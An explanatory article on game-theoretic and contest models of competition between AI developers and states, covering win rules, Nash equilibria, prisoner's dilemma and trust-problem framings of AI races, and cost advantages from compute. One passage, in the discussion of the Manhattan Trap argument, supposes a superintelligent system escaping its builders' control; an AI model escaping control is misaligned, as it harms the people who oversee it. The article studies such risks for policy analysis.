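# Contest and game-theoretic models of competition between AI developers

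## What the models describe and the terms they use

Contest and game-theoretic models of AI competition describe mathematically how rival AI developers act when each has to take the others' behaviour into account. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers build them to study who is likely to win, how hard each developer will try, and how the rivalry affects users and safety.

The players in these models usually stand for frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the best current capability. In September 2026, the four biggest labs were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese developers compete with them from some way behind. A player can also stand for a country. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms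 but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Three kinds of prize

In some models, developers compete to reach a goal first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, say that competition becomes a race when the first inventor earns a large premium. Their stylised case is a patent, which does not generally stop others from imitating the invention but still rewards the firm that files first far more than one that files a day later. In the AI version, the finish line is a level of capability that the modeller takes to be decisive. It is a large assumption that AI development has such a line.

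In other models, developers compete for customers, and there is no final winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, both firms earn profit at every moment, even the one that is behind. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

The last kind of prize is having a product or proposal chosen by a decision-maker, such as a ministry buying an AI system or a legislature deciding whose draft rules to adopt. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* (2007) gives the examples of a public contract, a research grant and the right to host the Olympic Games, where contenders spend money to present their case or to influence the jury. As in a race, the loser may get nothing, but the outcome depends on somebody's judgement rather than on who finishes first.

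A real company pursues all of these at once, and a strong new AI model may help with each. Modellers tend to isolate one because combining them quickly makes the mathematics hard.

### A game between two developers

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. A modeller defines a game by naming the players, listing the strategies open to each, and giving every player a payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, covering every occasion on which the player might have to choose. When all players choose once and simultaneously, a strategy is simply an action. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome. It is often money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions that it can also include being the winner or feeling guilt.

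Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch, which both want a government contract worth $100 million to whichever gets it. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, how much to spend on its bid. The money goes on engineers, test runs and a demonstration system, and the loser does not get it back. Suppose that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If Alder spends *a* million and Birch spends *b* million, Alder's expected payoff in millions of dollars is

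100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

and Birch's is the same with the letters exchanged. If Alder spends 16 and Birch spends 4, Alder wins with probability 16/20, or 80%. Its expected payoff is 80 − 16 = 64, and Birch's is 20 − 4 = 16.

This game is a contest, meaning that players spend resources to win a prize and do not recover the spending if they lose. Corchón breaks a contest down into its contenders, the actions they can take, the prize, a function that turns actions into chances of winning, and a function that gives the cost of each action. Economists call the function for chances of winning the contest success function, or more plainly, the win rule. Under the win rule in the example, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and spending a million costs a million.

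Corchón points out that the fraction *a* / (*a* + *b*) can also be read as a share of the prize instead of a chance of getting all of it. The formula can therefore give Alder's chance of arriving first, its chance of being the ministry's choice, or its share of the customers. The two readings are equivalent only for a player that is neutral about risk, meaning one that values a 50% chance of $100 million exactly as much as $50 million in hand. Corchón explicitly assumes this neutrality, which is easier to accept for a contract than for a prize on which the company's survival depends.

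### Nash equilibrium

How much should Alder spend? That depends on Birch. An extra million raises Alder's chance of winning, but by less and less as its spending grows, and Alder should stop at the point where one more million would add only a million to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative of its payoff to zero gives (*a* + *b*)² = 100*b*, so Alder's best reply to any spending *b* is

*a* = 10√*b* − *b*.

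If Birch spends 4, Alder's best reply is 20 − 4 = 16, as worked out above. Birch's best reply to 16 is 40 − 16 = 24, which gives it an expected payoff of 36, compared with 16 if it keeps spending 4. Alder's best reply to 24 is just under 25, and Birch's best reply to 25 is 25. When both spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 25, and neither can do better by changing its spending alone. For example, if Birch spends 25, Alder would expect about 24.4 from spending 20 and about 24.5 from spending 30.

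A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best that player can do against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself, as the pair 25 and 25 does.

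The chain of replies from 4 to 25 is a way to find the equilibrium. It doesn't describe how Alder and Birch behave, since in this game they choose once and simultaneously. The equilibrium also need not be good for the players. If both spent 5, they would still have even chances, and each would expect a net gain of 45 instead of 25. But neither would want to spend only 5 if it expected the other to do so.

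A game may also have more than one equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by switching to hares. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to deer alone catches nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that equilibrium loses much of its appeal as a prediction in such games, because something outside the game, such as past experience or a conversation beforehand, has to explain why the players expect one equilibrium and not the other.

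### Mixed strategies

In a variant of the example, the ministry always gives the contract to the developer that spends more, and tosses a coin if they tie. Spending 25 each is no longer stable, because Alder could spend 26, win for certain and keep 74. Birch would then prefer to spend 27, and so on upwards. Close to 100, the winner keeps almost nothing and the loser would have done better to spend nothing. But if Birch spends nothing, Alder does best to cut its spending to almost nothing, and Birch can then win by spending slightly more. So no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

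The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with set probabilities, and its payoff is the average of those actions' payoffs, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose Birch draws its spending at random from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. If Alder spends 30, it beats Birch 30% of the time, so it expects to win 30 and pays 30. If it spends 70, it expects to win 70 and pays 70. Every amount in this range gives Alder an average payoff of zero, so drawing at random in the same way is as good a reply as any. The same is true for Birch, so the two random draws form a Nash equilibrium.

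Economists use this indifference to find mixed equilibria in general. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies two-player contests in which the higher effort wins and a player's effort may also change what the prize is worth to the other player. In one case, two lobbyists donate to a politician who is still running for office. Each donation raises the chance that the politician will be able to return the favour to whichever lobbyist wins it. The paper solves such games by requiring that every effort level a player might choose give that player the same expected payoff.

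A common interpretation is that a mixed strategy describes what the rival can know, not that a board of directors sets its budget at random. Birch may have firm reasons for the amount it picks, but Alder cannot predict that amount and would take advantage if it could.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Spending in the contract example can take any value, so his theorem does not cover it directly, and contest theorists have had to prove separately that an equilibrium exists. Corchón proves this for a broad class of contests between identical players with win rules like the first one above, and Betto and Thomas prove it for two-player contests in which the higher effort wins.

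The order of moves and private information can also change any of these games. A developer that moves second can respond to what it has seen, so the first mover has to choose with that response in mind. When information is private, a developer does not know its rival's costs, payoffs or progress, and has to choose against a range of possible rivals.

### Where the models come from

One group of these models grew out of research on rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending money to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly or a subsidy, instead of producing something. Gordon Tullock wrote the seminal papers in 1967 and 1980, and the second introduced the win rule on which most later work builds. The rule raises each player's spending to some power, and a player's share of the resulting total is their chance of winning. A power of 1 gives the rule in the first version of the contract example,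 while a power of 0 means that spending makes no difference.

The other line starts with patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each of several identical firms makes a single investment. Each firm's completion date is random, but a larger investment makes it earlier on average. The firm that finishes first takes the whole prize. If Alder's investment gives it a rate of 0.3 discoveries a year and Birch's gives it 0.2, the first discovery comes after 1/(0.3 + 0.2) = 2 years on average, and the probability that Alder makes it is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Alder's chance of winning is again its share of a total, with rates of discovery in place of dollars. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) examines this resemblance.

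Fudenberg and colleagues objected that Loury's game is not really a race, because a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. In their own models, the chance grows with accumulated experience or the work must pass through stages, and they asked when a small head start is enough to make a rival give up. They also studied firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg used such a delay again in 2026, when he and Koh modeled AI firms that can hide their internal capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), let competitors vary their effort during the race and studied how effort changes as the rivals get closer or further apart.

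The two traditions differ on whether the contestants' effort has social value. In a fight over a monopoly, the spending produces nothing of value to society, and Corchón remarks that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many such contests. The same planner might well subsidise a research contest, because the losers' work or the faster arrival of the invention has value. Competition between AI developers involves both kinds of spending. Users may benefit from the money Alder spends on a better system even if Birch gets the contract, but not from the money Alder spends on dinners with officials.

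Neither tradition included the possibility that the research itself might cause a disaster for everyone, even the winner. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added this possibility in the first formal model of an AI race, which they circulated in 2013.

### The choices a modeller makes

Anybody who wants to model Alder and Birch has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order.

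| Choice | What has to be settled for Alder and Birch |
| --- | --- |
| Payoffs | What is winning worth to each, and does it matter to the loser who won? |
| Win rule | Does the higher effort always win, or only more often? |
| Costs | Can one of them produce the same bid for less? |
| Positions | Do the proposals differ on something about which the players disagree, such as how strict a rule should be? |
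| Risk | Can haste cause a disaster that hurts both? |
| Time | Do they choose once, or keep adjusting as they watch each other? |
| Numbers | How large are the prize, the costs and the risk, and on what evidence? |
| Tests | Do people, AI systems or actual companies behave as the model predicts? |

A result may not hold if these choices change. In the contract example, changing only the win rule moved each player's spending from a fixed 25 to a random amount between 0 and 100, and cut the expected payoff from 25 to zero.

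The mathematics does not determine which version fits a real contract. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes game theory as a toolbox, and says that much of the hard work often lies in building a game that captures the relevant aspects of a real situation. The models are also hard to refute for this reason. If Alder and Birch were real and spent 60 each, the idea of equilibrium, the win rule, or the assumption that they wanted only the contract could be wrong.

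## Setting the payoffs: is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the contract example, Alder and Birch chose how much to spend. In public debate about AI races, people mostly assume a cruder choice, in which each developer either races at full speed or holds back for safety. Alder faces four outcomes: both race, both hold back, Alder races alone, or Alder holds back alone. How Alder ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing.

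The most famous of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so betrayal is a dominant strategy. But both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

We can identify the game from two facts alone: Alder's best reply to a rival that holds back and its best reply to a rival that races.

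| Best reply if Birch holds back | Best reply if Birch races | Game, if Birch's payoffs mirror Alder's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma if both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, "deadlock" if they prefer mutual racing |
| Hold back | Race | Trust problem, with two equilibria |
| Hold back | Hold back | "Harmony": restraint is dominant |
| Race | Hold back | "Chicken": each wants to do the opposite of the other |

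The trust problem is the stag hunt under another name. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

### A worked example

Suppose winning is worth 1 to either developer and losing is worth 0.2, since the loser can still use some of what the winner built. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. If either races, a disaster happens with probability *d*, in which case both get −1 instead of their prizes.

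If both hold back, each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A lone racer would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 without the danger, and 0.92(1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.92 − 1.92*d* with it. The same steps give Alder's other payoffs.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder holds back | 0.6 | 0.28 − 1.28*d* |
| Alder races | 0.92 − 1.92*d* | 0.6 − 1.6*d* |

If Birch races, Alder does better by racing too for any *d* below 1, because the danger is present either way. If Birch holds back, racing is better for Alder only when 0.92 − 1.92*d* exceeds 0.6, or when *d* is below 1/6. Below 1/6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *d* = 0.1, for example, Alder gets 0.73 from racing alone, 0.6 from mutual restraint, 0.44 from mutual racing and 0.15 from holding back alone. Above 1/6, the game becomes a trust problem. At *d* = 0.3, racing alone gives Alder only 0.34, so it would hold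 back if it were sure that Birch would too.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats trust as the probability that one company assigns to the other's cooperation, and compares expected payoffs. In this example, Alder should hold back if it thinks Birch will do the same with a probability above (1 − *d*)/(5*d*). This threshold is 80% when *d* is 0.2 and 47% when *d* is 0.3. When *d* is just above 1/6, mutual restraint is an equilibrium but a fragile one, because each company must be almost certain that the other will hold back.

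### When each racer adds its own risk

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives an example in which a second racer adds no danger. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down, so once one tenant lights candles, the other might as well too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, and suggests that people could drift into it by habit if the candles used to be small and harmless.

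Now suppose each racer independently causes a disaster with probability *d*. If both race, they avoid disaster with probability (1 − *d*)², and each expects 1.6(1 − *d*)² − 1. A developer that holds back alone expects 1.28(1 − *d*) − 1, as before. Racing against a racer is now better only if *d* is below 1/5. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for *d* below 1/6 and a trust problem between 1/6 and 1/5. Above 1/5, holding back is best whatever Birch does.

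In Conitzer's own game, the players are companies or countries deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one, and so on. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to each player. If the damage from both players adds up, there is no trust problem at any *r*. At *r* = 1/4 both start and are better off for it, at 3/4 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 neither wants to start. If the damage doesn't add up at all, *r* = 3/2 creates the same trust problem as the flammable house. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere in between.

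A second racer could also more than double the risk, for instance if each developer cuts its testing because the other is close behind. Suppose the risk is 10% with one racer and 30% with two. If both race, each gets a payoff of 0.12, which is less than the 0.15 it would get by holding back while the other races. Racing alone still gives a payoff of 0.73. The game is then chicken, and each developer would try to convince the other that it was going to race no matter what.

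### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the two-by-two game to countries such as the United States and China. They wrote the paper for RAND, the research organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

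Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated strategy, without seeing the other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first country gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

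(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust problem if the inequality goes the other way. The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. With the numbers of the worked example, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A lone racer in that example expects to lose 1.92*d* to disaster, and setting this equal to 0.32 gives *d* = 1/6 again.

Despite its title, the paper therefore describes two games, and it doesn't estimate the four quantities that determine which one applies. It concludes only that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the gain from being first outweighs the risk.

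Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic because in their model it would require, among other things, that a country be more likely to come first if it holds back. But that requirement depends on an assumption they list among the model's limitations, that one accelerating country already causes the whole of *c*. If a second accelerating country added enough further cost, chicken could arise with ordinary values of *x*.

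### The argument for a trust problem

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent military inferiority might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI system able to defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. The few people controlling such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

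For the argument to work, the dangers must make even an unopposed project worse than mutual restraint. Showing that mutual racing is bad for both isn't enough, since that is true of every prisoner's dilemma. Loss of control plausibly meets this test, and so does a pre-emptive attack, because a state without its own ASI project has even more reason to stop its rival's. Concentration of power is less convincing as a harm to the player, because the officials who choose to race might themselves gain the power.

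In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state concerned with survival would then build ASI. Restraint is the better choice only if it makes the rival's restraint likely, which is why Katzke and Futerman stress verification. Verification lets each side see that the other is keeping to the agreement, without changing the payoffs.

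Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The printed table swaps the last two if one reads the row player's payoff first, as is usual. Cooperation would then be dominant and there would be no trust problem to solve, but the surrounding text describes the intended game correctly.

Fortune (2026) also published an argument that global AI competition is a stag hunt, with the stag being the larger benefit that countries could get from cooperating in policy, governance and trade. People can therefore call the competition a stag hunt because they believe in shared gains or because they believe in a shared danger.

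### A front-runner and a laggard

So far the players have been equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of which one, the front-runner, is ahead by a capability gap Δ. Each state either races to ASI or pauses. If both do the same, the front-runner wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

a logistic curve that starts at one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The larger σ is, the more slowly it rises.

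If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Racing also lets a state compete as if its capability were 0.15 higher. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Only the winner's choice affects the risk.

The appendix derives how large *C* must be for each state to pause. Write *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, *s* = 0.85 for the safety of racing, and *B* = 0.15/σ for the boost. If its rival pauses, the state pauses too when

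*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, it pauses when

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and there is no gap, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 for both states. Both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between the thresholds they have a trust problem, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. Roussel and colleagues call these three cases Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

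A gap of 0.2 makes the game asymmetric. The front-runner would win 88% of the time if both paused, and racing alone would raise the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%. The front-runner pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing against a pausing rival until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, which is the fourth world, Subversion. A symmetric two-by-two game can't have this outcome as its only equilibrium.

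Some of this is built into the formulas. They use the same value, 0.15, for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, though the surveys give no reason to set the two equal. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. The parameter therefore measures how much luck decides the winner. A pause in this model also leads to ASI, with no risk, rather than to a world without ASI.

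They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 as signs that states perceive a higher *C*. This evidence bears on whether *C* is rising, but it doesn't establish that any government's *C* is above 1.6 or any other threshold.

### The dispute over the label

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, responds to writers who think it is hopeless to seek an agreement to stop the race. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expected any arms control around superintelligence to be extremely unstable. Another, Hunter Ash, argued on Twitter that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%, because a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working system.

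In the essay's model, both sides get zero if neither builds ASI. A side that builds it first and keeps control gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. With probability *q*, the first builder loses control and both sides lose *D*. A lone builder's expected payoff is therefore (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above this threshold, the game is a trust problem. Ash's threshold of 50% is right if *D* equals *W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%.

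How bad it is to lose doesn't affect this threshold, but it does in the models by Abraham and Roussel and their colleagues. They differ because mutual restraint in the essay means that nobody builds ASI, so there is no loser, while in the other two models it means a slower and safer contest, which somebody still loses.

One reader replied that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who values what a victorious ASI could do with the resources of the universe. The reader added that a leader who expects ASI to cure ageing may see fast development as a matter of personal survival. The essayist answered that government decision-makers do not consider life extension, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. Another reader proposed a game in which a strike by either side ruins both. The essayist replied that this happens in the model only when doom is certain, but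 that restraint could become dominant at lower probabilities if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause the disaster. This agrees with the example in which each racer adds its own risk.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust problem, so seeing developers race does not show which game they are playing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares that inference to watching champions play aggressive chess and concluding that they must be in a tournament. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may be needed but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. That view fits a trust problem equally well, because in both games holding back alone is worse than joining the race. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that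 all the others would stop.

### From states to companies

Abraham, Katzke, Roussel and their colleagues have states in mind, while Conitzer and the 2026 essay allow for either states or companies. The algebra is the same for both, but the payoffs differ, mainly in how much a disaster takes from each. Katzke and Futerman's states fear for their survival. A company can lose at most what it owns, and *The Role of Cooperation* warns that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophic failures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that each lab bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. If disaster in the worked example leaves a company with 0 instead of −1, the payoff from racing alone is 0.92(1 − *d*), and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until *d* reaches about 35%, rather than 17%.

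On the other hand, companies answer to governments, which can change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation* describes how liability and fines make it less profitable to skimp on safety while rivals invest in it. Customers who pay more for safe products also raise the value of responsible development, according to the paper. It adds that the people who run and work for companies care about more than profit, and that treating them as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

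### Where this step goes wrong

A modeller can easily choose payoffs that produce the game they wanted, often without noticing. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 0.6 because somebody still wins. If restraint instead means that neither developer builds anything and both get 0, with everything else unchanged, the game is a deadlock for *d* below 0.375, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 0.48, and a trust problem above that. Two modellers who agree that the risk is 30% could therefore report different games, one a trust problem and the other a deadlock, only because they disagree about what happens if nobody races.

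Another mistake is to treat disaster as only the loser's problem. If the winner in the worked example always keeps its prize and only the loser faces the danger, a lone racer expects 0.92 − 0.12*d*, which never falls below 0.80, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma even when disaster is certain. An argument that counts the harm from a rival's AI but assumes one's own will be safe has this structure. Some laboratory games do the reverse. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and only the winner risks a setback. This could represent a product scandal, but not a disaster that harms everyone.

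Finally, a one-shot game can misrepresent a choice that developers make repeatedly. In a single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, which is deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If the risk of a setback is above about 13%, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones, although the unsafe choice still has the higher payoff in every round.

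Repetition also allows players to reward and punish each other, and *The Role of Cooperation* concedes that its one-shot games probably make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues find that countries can sustain restraint if it brings good returns before AGI arrives and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The threat of future punishment is a weaker deterrent when players think AGI is near.

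## Choosing the rule that decides who wins, and adding a cost advantage

In the race-or-hold-back games, the modeller assumed that a lone racer would win 90% of the time. When Alder and Birch instead choose how much effort to make, the modeller needs a win rule, which determines how much luck matters and whether the chances of winning depend on the ratio of their efforts or the difference between them.

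Suppose the contract is now worth $12 million to either developer, and each unit of effort improves a bid by a fixed amount. A unit costs Alder $1 million and Birch $2 million, so Alder has a cost advantage.

### The lottery rule

The lottery rule is Tullock's rule with a power of 1, as in the first version of the contract example: a developer's chance of winning is its share of total effort. With a prize *V* and unit costs *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, Alder's expected payoff is *Va*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*ᴬ*a*. Setting its derivative to zero gives *Vb*/(*a* + *b*)² = *c*ᴬ, and the same step for Birch gives *Va*/(*a* + *b*)² = *c*ᴮ. Dividing one equation by the other shows that efforts are in inverse proportion to costs, and substituting back gives

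*a* = *Vc*ᴮ/(*c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ)² and *b* = *Vc*ᴬ/(*c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ)².

Here Alder makes an effort of 24/9, or 2.67, and Birch 12/9, or 1.33. Alder wins two thirds of the time. Each spends 2.67 million, because Birch pays twice as much per unit for half as many units. Alder's expected profit is 5.33 million and Birch's is 1.33 million.

The lottery rule suits contests in which a weak effort still has a real chance of winning, such as a race to a discovery whose date is partly random. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (2018) reports that Baye and Hoppe showed contests of this type to be strategically equivalent to patent races and innovation tournaments. The rule can also describe a decision-maker who, as in *Inside the West Wing* (2022), sees the evidence for each side with some random error and picks the side that looks better supported. The lottery rule follows if evidence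 grows with the logarithm of effort, so that doubling a small effort adds as much evidence as doubling a large one.

A modeller can change the amount of luck by changing the power in Tullock's rule, here written *r*. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, give a formula for the equilibrium, which in terms of costs means that each developer spends

*rVβ*ʳ/(1 + *β*ʳ)², where *β* = *c*ᴮ/*c*ᴬ.

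With *r* = 1/2, the contest is noisier than the plain lottery. Each spends only 1.46 million, and Alder's chance of winning falls to 59%. Powers above 1 make the contest more decisive. In this example the formula works only up to about *r* = 1.38. Above that, Birch would lose money on average by competing, so it would stay out.

The limit is tighter when developers compete in several fields at once. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two players with unequal costs whose prizes depend on how many fields each wins. With three fields, *r* must be at most 1/2 to guarantee a single equilibrium in fixed efforts for any costs and any division of the prize.

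### The all-pay rule

As *r* grows without limit, the higher effort becomes certain to win. Economists call this case an all-pay auction, because losers pay their bids too. This model suits contests with almost no luck in the judging, such as a tender decided by an automatic test score or a public leaderboard.

Like the earlier version with equal costs, this one has no equilibrium in fixed amounts of effort. Alder and Birch still outbid each other until Birch drops out, now at an effort of 6, where its cost would equal the value of the prize. Alder then cuts its effort, which brings Birch back in.

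Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out the equilibrium in mixed strategies. Alder draws its effort at random, with every level from 0 to 6 equally likely. Birch makes no effort half the time and otherwise draws from the same range in the same way. If Birch makes an effort of *x*, it beats Alder with probability *x*/6, which is worth 2*x* and costs 2*x*, so Birch expects zero from every effort in the range. If Alder makes an effort of *x*, it wins with probability 1/2 + *x*/12, which is worth 6 + *x* and costs *x*, so Alder always expects 6. Birch enters half the time and wins half of those contests, so it wins a quarter of all contests.

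In general, if Alder has the lower cost, it draws from 0 to *V*/*c*ᴮ and expects a payoff of *V*(1 − *c*ᴬ/*c*ᴮ). Birch stays out with probability 1 − *c*ᴬ/*c*ᴮ and wins with probability *c*ᴬ/(2*c*ᴮ). Alder's range depends on Birch's cost, not its own, because Alder has to randomize in a way that keeps Birch indifferent.

A developer can't pick its research results in advance. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) extends the all-pay model to identical players who each choose a probability distribution of performance, at a cost that depends on its shape. When the model is applied to risky research, competitors put in more effort than a planner acting for all of them would choose, and breakthroughs come too early. More unequal prizes raise average performance but also make it riskier.

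### Logit rules

Under a logit rule, the odds depend on the gap between the efforts. Alder's chance of winning is

*e*^(*ka*)/(*e*^(*ka*) + *e*^(*kb*)),

so each unit of lead multiplies its odds by *e*ᵏ. In *Inside the West Wing*, this rule replaces the lottery rule if evidence grows in proportion to effort. It suits customers or officials who compare two products and sometimes prefer the slightly worse one. Some economists use "logit" more broadly, for any rule that gives each player its share of some function of effort, which would include the lottery. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, divide profits between two AI firms by what they call a logit rule in their leading example.

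Let *k* = 0.5 and keep the unit costs of 1 and 2. If Alder wins with probability *p*, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.5 × 12 × *p*(1 − *p*) = 6*p*(1 − *p*) to either developer. This is never more than 1.5, which is below Birch's unit cost of 2, so Birch makes no effort. Alder adds effort until 6*p*(1 − *p*) falls to its own unit cost of 1, which happens at an effort of 2.63 and a 79% chance of winning. Birch still wins 21% of the time. Its expected payoff of 2.54 million is nearly double what it gets under the lottery rule, where a developer that makes no effort never beats one that does.

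Under this rule, an extra unit of effort is worth the same to both developers. If their unit costs are constant but different, they can't both make an effort in an equilibrium where each chooses a fixed level of effort. Modellers therefore usually assume that each further unit costs more than the last. Goel and Goyal use costs that rise with the square of effort. If effort *x* costs Alder *x*²/2 and Birch *x*², the equilibrium efforts are 1.45 and 0.73, and Alder wins 59% of the time.

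Gan applies a logit rule to frontier labs, using arrival dates instead of efforts. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^0.075. A one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of each of two rivals wins 55% of the time. If every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change, and Gan notes that the logit is the only standard rule with this property. Under the lottery rule, by contrast, adding 10 units to both Alder's and Birch's efforts would cut Alder's chance from 67% to 53%.

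Gan chose 0.075 so that three racing labs would put half their compute into research, rather than estimating it from how customers respond to a head start. Halving that sensitivity lowers the share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most the model allows.

### What makes one AI developer cheaper

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs, is the easiest cost to put into these formulas. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets each developer buy compute at its own price. Performance equals a constant times compute raised to a power, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. When the power is below 1, a lottery in performance is a noisier lottery in compute. Leaving out spending on safety, a developer that pays half its rival's price would win 59% of the time with a power of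 1/2, the value in the paper's examples, compared with 67% with a power of 1.

Their model can also represent other advantages. Better researchers raise the constant, so the same compute gives more performance. Data is harder to fit in, because Jensen and colleagues treat compute as the only input, although they acknowledge that adding compute without adding data is inefficient. They also find that a small discount on compute for one developer can make a disaster more likely, since the developer may put the savings into performance. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful.

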